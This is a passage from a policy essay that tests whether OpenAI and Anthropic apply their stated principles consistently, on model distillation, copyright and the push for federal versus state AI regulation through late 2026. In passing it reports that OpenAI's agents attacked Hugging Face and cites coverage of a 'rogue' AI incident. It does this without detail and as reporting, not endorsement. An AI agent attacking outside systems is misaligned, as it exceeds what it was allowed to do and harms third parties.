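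Turley's remark doesn't prove that publishers lost readers. Another economist working for OpenAI studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT didn't reduce their visits to the publishers' sites, and the Times's revenue has grown. The lawyers Digiday consulted disagreed about how much the documents would hurt the defence. But Turley knew the products well and was speaking privately, so his opinion is hard to dismiss.

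OpenAI's lawyers argue that losing customers to new work doesn't count as harm in copyright law unless that work copies protected expression. By this reasoning, OpenAI's losses to DeepSeek shouldn't count either, because a distilled model produces new answers. If Chhabria was right that a flood of competing works can count as harm, OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek would be more consistent, but OpenAI might also have to pay the authors.

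### How much inconsistency is left

| Distinction | Stated before the lab needed it? | Does it also count against the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken contracts | Yes | Partly, if the lab ignored websites' rules |
| False accounts | No need | Partly, over pirated books |
| Lost safeguards | Apparently not | No, but it doesn't cover careful rivals |
| National security | Yes | No, but it covers only some foreign rivals |
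| Direct substitution | Yes, in copyright law | Yes for news, much less for novels |

The objection to the use of false accounts holds up best, especially for Anthropic. The argument from contract also holds up as a legal point. Together they justify the complaints about the Chinese labs, if the facts are as Anthropic describes them. National security makes those complaints more urgent.

AI labs most clearly claim a freedom that they deny to others when they train on books they have bought but forbid paying customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic can buy a novel for $15 and train Claude on it even if the author objects. In October 2024, Penguin Random House began printing a notice in its books that forbids such training, but if the use is fair, the notice probably makes no difference. The novel's author can pay for Claude's answers under her own name and still may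 not train a competing model on them.

Meta also trained on pirated books and defends that as fair use, but in July 2024 it changed the Llama licence to let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models. The change was convenient for Meta, which wasn't yet selling access to its models. OpenAI doesn't restrict this use of outputs from its open gpt-oss models either, but it does for the models it sells.

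The labs' objections to false accounts don't help to score them, because almost any company would object. The ban on honest rivals is more informative, and at the rates from the worked calculation it would favour the incentive explanation by 2.25 to 1 for each lab. But a principled lab might impose such a ban because it couldn't easily tell careful rivals from careless ones. If 60% of principled labs would do so, instead of the usual 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. A lab could improve its score by letting paying customers train on answers about harmless subjects. It would lose some sales, but its case against false accounts would be no weaker.

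## Calls for national regulation

Labs defend themselves under existing law, but they also ask for new laws. OpenAI has said since 2023 that AI needs regulation, and since 2024 that the rules should come from the federal government rather than the states. This may be a sincere view, or a polite way of opposing a state law when no national one is coming. The position becomes difficult for a lab when lawmakers propose a binding national rule and the lab has to decide whether to back it.

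### From licences to a light touch

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence if a company broke its safety standards, and outside experts would audit the models.

A week later, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon took this back. The AI Act is a single binding law for 27 countries, which someone who opposes a patchwork of laws should want. In June 2023, Time magazine reported, based on documents from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the draft. The company had argued that a general-purpose system like GPT-3 shouldn't count as high-risk in itself.

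That is a reasonable point, since most people use such systems for harmless things. OpenAI also made it in September 2022, eight months before Altman's testimony, so OpenAI didn't breach a principle Altman had already stated. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to do. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with binding duties.

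In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who had led the hearing, published an outline for an independent body that would license advanced AI. The outline closely resembled Altman's proposal, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have campaigned for it.

By March 2025, the big AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). OpenAI sent its submission to the White House that month. On May 8, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He wanted one federal framework with a "light touch" and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules.

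### Opposing the states

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that federal policy, rather than a patchwork of state laws, should govern frontier AI. Wiener answered that he would also prefer Congress to act, but that it hadn't and probably wouldn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

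OpenAI had backed some federal bills that summer. The most relevant one would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but the institute's standards were voluntary. So when OpenAI told California to leave the matter to Congress, it wasn't supporting any binding federal alternative.

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). OpenAI's White House submission had asked for similar relief from state rules. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. The bill had little chance of passing, but it would have set binding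 national rules, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have supported it.

OpenAI became friendlier to some state laws over the next year. Its *Public policy agenda* supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Supporting them required little sacrifice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills that resembled existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had failed.

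OpenAI's support for another Illinois bill is hard to reconcile with the argument for national rules. In April 2026, the company backed SB 3444, which would limit when people can sue AI developers over disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI had told California to wait for Congress when the state wanted to add to the company's duties, but it backed Illinois's protection from lawsuits without telling that state to wait.

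### Political money

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees, in August 2025 with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. The network had more than $100 million in commitments and said it wanted a national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. If he won, he would help write national rules, so opposing him makes sense only as an objection to the kind of rules he favours.

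Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The money was the Brockmans' own, and a company can't dictate its president's donations. But Brockman has a great deal of authority at OpenAI, and his spending opposed a law the company says it supports. It would be fairer to treat this as evidence about OpenAI's leaders than as a decision by the company.

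Meta put $65 million into its own campaign for the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a reporter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz took the withdrawal as a sign that opposing regulation had become less popular.

### The call of September 2026

OpenAI began to change its position that summer. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, it published a blueprint on June 2 for a federal framework based on what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard. In 2024, OpenAI had described state laws as an obstacle to such a standard.

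In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, but only for the few labs building the most capable systems. He named no federal bill but endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.

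Lehane admitted that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of these bills in the past and said a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had lobbied against some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill on auditors the same day. OpenAI's support can therefore hardly have affected the outcome.

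Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced a binding federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would make frontier developers publish their plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits. On September 15, Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

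The best evidence that OpenAI meant what it said about national rules is that the heaviest duties would fall on OpenAI itself. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need continuous outside assessment, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

But the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports, which made it cheaper to support as state laws became more likely. In a hypothetical case, the federal audits would cost a lab $100 million a year, and the state rules they displaced would have cost $150 million. If the lab sees a 20% chance of those state rules, the federal bill has a net expected cost of $70 million a year. At a 60% chance, the net cost is $10 million. The lab's support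 could therefore grow without any change in its concern about risk.

OpenAI had other reasons to want a moderate law. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it was preparing to go public. Lehane had told Axios in May that bad politics could crush AI companies, according to *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). The request that Congress act before adjourning also fits both explanations. Someone alarmed about AI would want a law soon, and someone who expected a stricter Congress in January would have even more reason to hurry.

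OpenAI hasn't backed every proposal. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that on the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, other lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. That is closer than private audits to the agency Altman wanted in 2023, which could have revoked a company's licence. Lehane's September post didn't mention the kill switch bill, although he wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

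The company did endorse another binding federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, in May, but the bill's duties fall mainly on social media companies. Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, said that almost the only opponents left were Mark Zuckerberg and his lobbyists, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Supporting a law that mostly constrains Meta doesn't show much about OpenAI's view of rules for itself.

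### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

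Signing was convenient for all six, since a voluntary promise is less burdensome than a law and pleases the president. OpenAI had said twenty days earlier that voluntary commitments weren't enough, but Lehane had also proposed voluntary standards as a supplement to legislation, so signing the accord was consistent with his position. OpenAI would breach that position if it later cited the accord as a reason for Congress not to act.

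### Anthropic's record

Anthropic faced several of the same decisions as OpenAI. In July 2024, it asked for changes to SB 1047, and the legislature made many of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. That week, OpenAI opposed the bill, which would have covered both companies. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules.

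SB 53 mostly required developers to publish their safety plans. Amodei had proposed similar disclosure for the whole industry that June, and Anthropic already did much of it under its own scaling policy, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The law therefore placed little new burden on Anthropic and may have placed more on less prepared rivals.

Critics close to the White House argue that such laws protect the leading labs by raising costs for smaller ones. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year would use 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but about 0.02% of Anthropic's in May 2026. However, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt small companies from their heaviest requirements. The laws are most likely to hurt large rivals that have been less careful, and their purpose is to make those companies more careful.

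Opposing the ten-year ban on state laws was riskier, because the administration wanted to limit those laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban in June 2025, but accepted that a national standard might later override state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was about 0.14% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but it put the company in open opposition to Leading the Future while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

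In its own framework that June, Anthropic (2026) said that any override of state law should be narrow, and that states should keep full authority without a strong federal law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department couldn't set standards for them.

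The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft required the court to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. No other part of the government could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

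After the Commerce Department's restrictions in June, Anthropic would have gained a lot from this protection. But after the Pentagon dispute, it also had principled grounds for wanting a court involved. Some of the draft's provisions were stricter than those in the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft weaker than that act but "more than other frontier labs have done".

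Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the bill didn't contain everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz objected that the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have met them. Cimino's reply weakens the criticism, but Anthropic had drafted the bill when alarm about AI gave it unusual influence, and it asked for less than what two members of Congress had already proposed.

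### Better bills and greater risks

A lab can support regulation without supporting every bill. Bullock himself thought the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. A sincere supporter of regulation could also have objected to SB 1047 because its duties were vague, or to the Kill Switch Act because a president might abuse it.

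OpenAI's other explanation is that the risks have grown. They plainly have, but its support for binding rules didn't grow with them. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, when the models were weakest, and called pre-release approval disastrous in 2025, when they were much stronger. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory rules again. Growing risk may explain the 2026 change, but it can't explain the 2025 one. Competition from DeepSeek or the arrival of an administration that disliked regulation might explain that change.

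The table shows how seldom the argument for a national rule coincided with support for one.

| Occasion | Binding national or EU-wide rule on offer? | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Yes | Lobbied to narrow it |
| Senators' licensing outline, 2023 | Yes, in outline | No apparent campaign for it |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | No | Opposed it, asked for federal policy |
| Ban on state laws, 2025 | No | Had asked for relief from state rules |
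| Federal evaluation bill, 2025 | Yes | No apparent support |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Yes | No apparent support |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Yes | Backed parts, including audits |
| White House accord, 2026 | No, voluntary | Signed |

Leaving out the EU lobbying, which mostly came before the principle, OpenAI backed a binding rule on one of the four occasions when doing so went against its interests. At the rates from the worked calculation, this record favours the incentive explanation by 1.9 to 1. But such bills vary in quality, and if even a sincere supporter of regulation would back only 40% of them, the same record favours the principle by 1.2 to 1. If a lab guided by its incentives also had a 40% chance of backing the FRONTIER Act, given the pressure that September, the record again favours the incentive explanation, by 3.4 to 1.

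The two clearest occasions when the principle went against Anthropic's interests were the ban on state laws, which it opposed in keeping with the principle, and the draft bill, where it didn't follow the principle. Together, they favor principle as the explanation for Anthropic's positions by 2.7 to 1. Counting its half-hearted support for SB 1047 as well would raise the ratio to 16 to 1, which seems too generous because its letter on that bill expressed so many doubts.

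On November 19, Trahan proposed a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive and add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and she may advance the new version without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This version would separate the two halves of OpenAI's principle, because a lab that mainly wants binding safety rules could support it, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would gain little from it.
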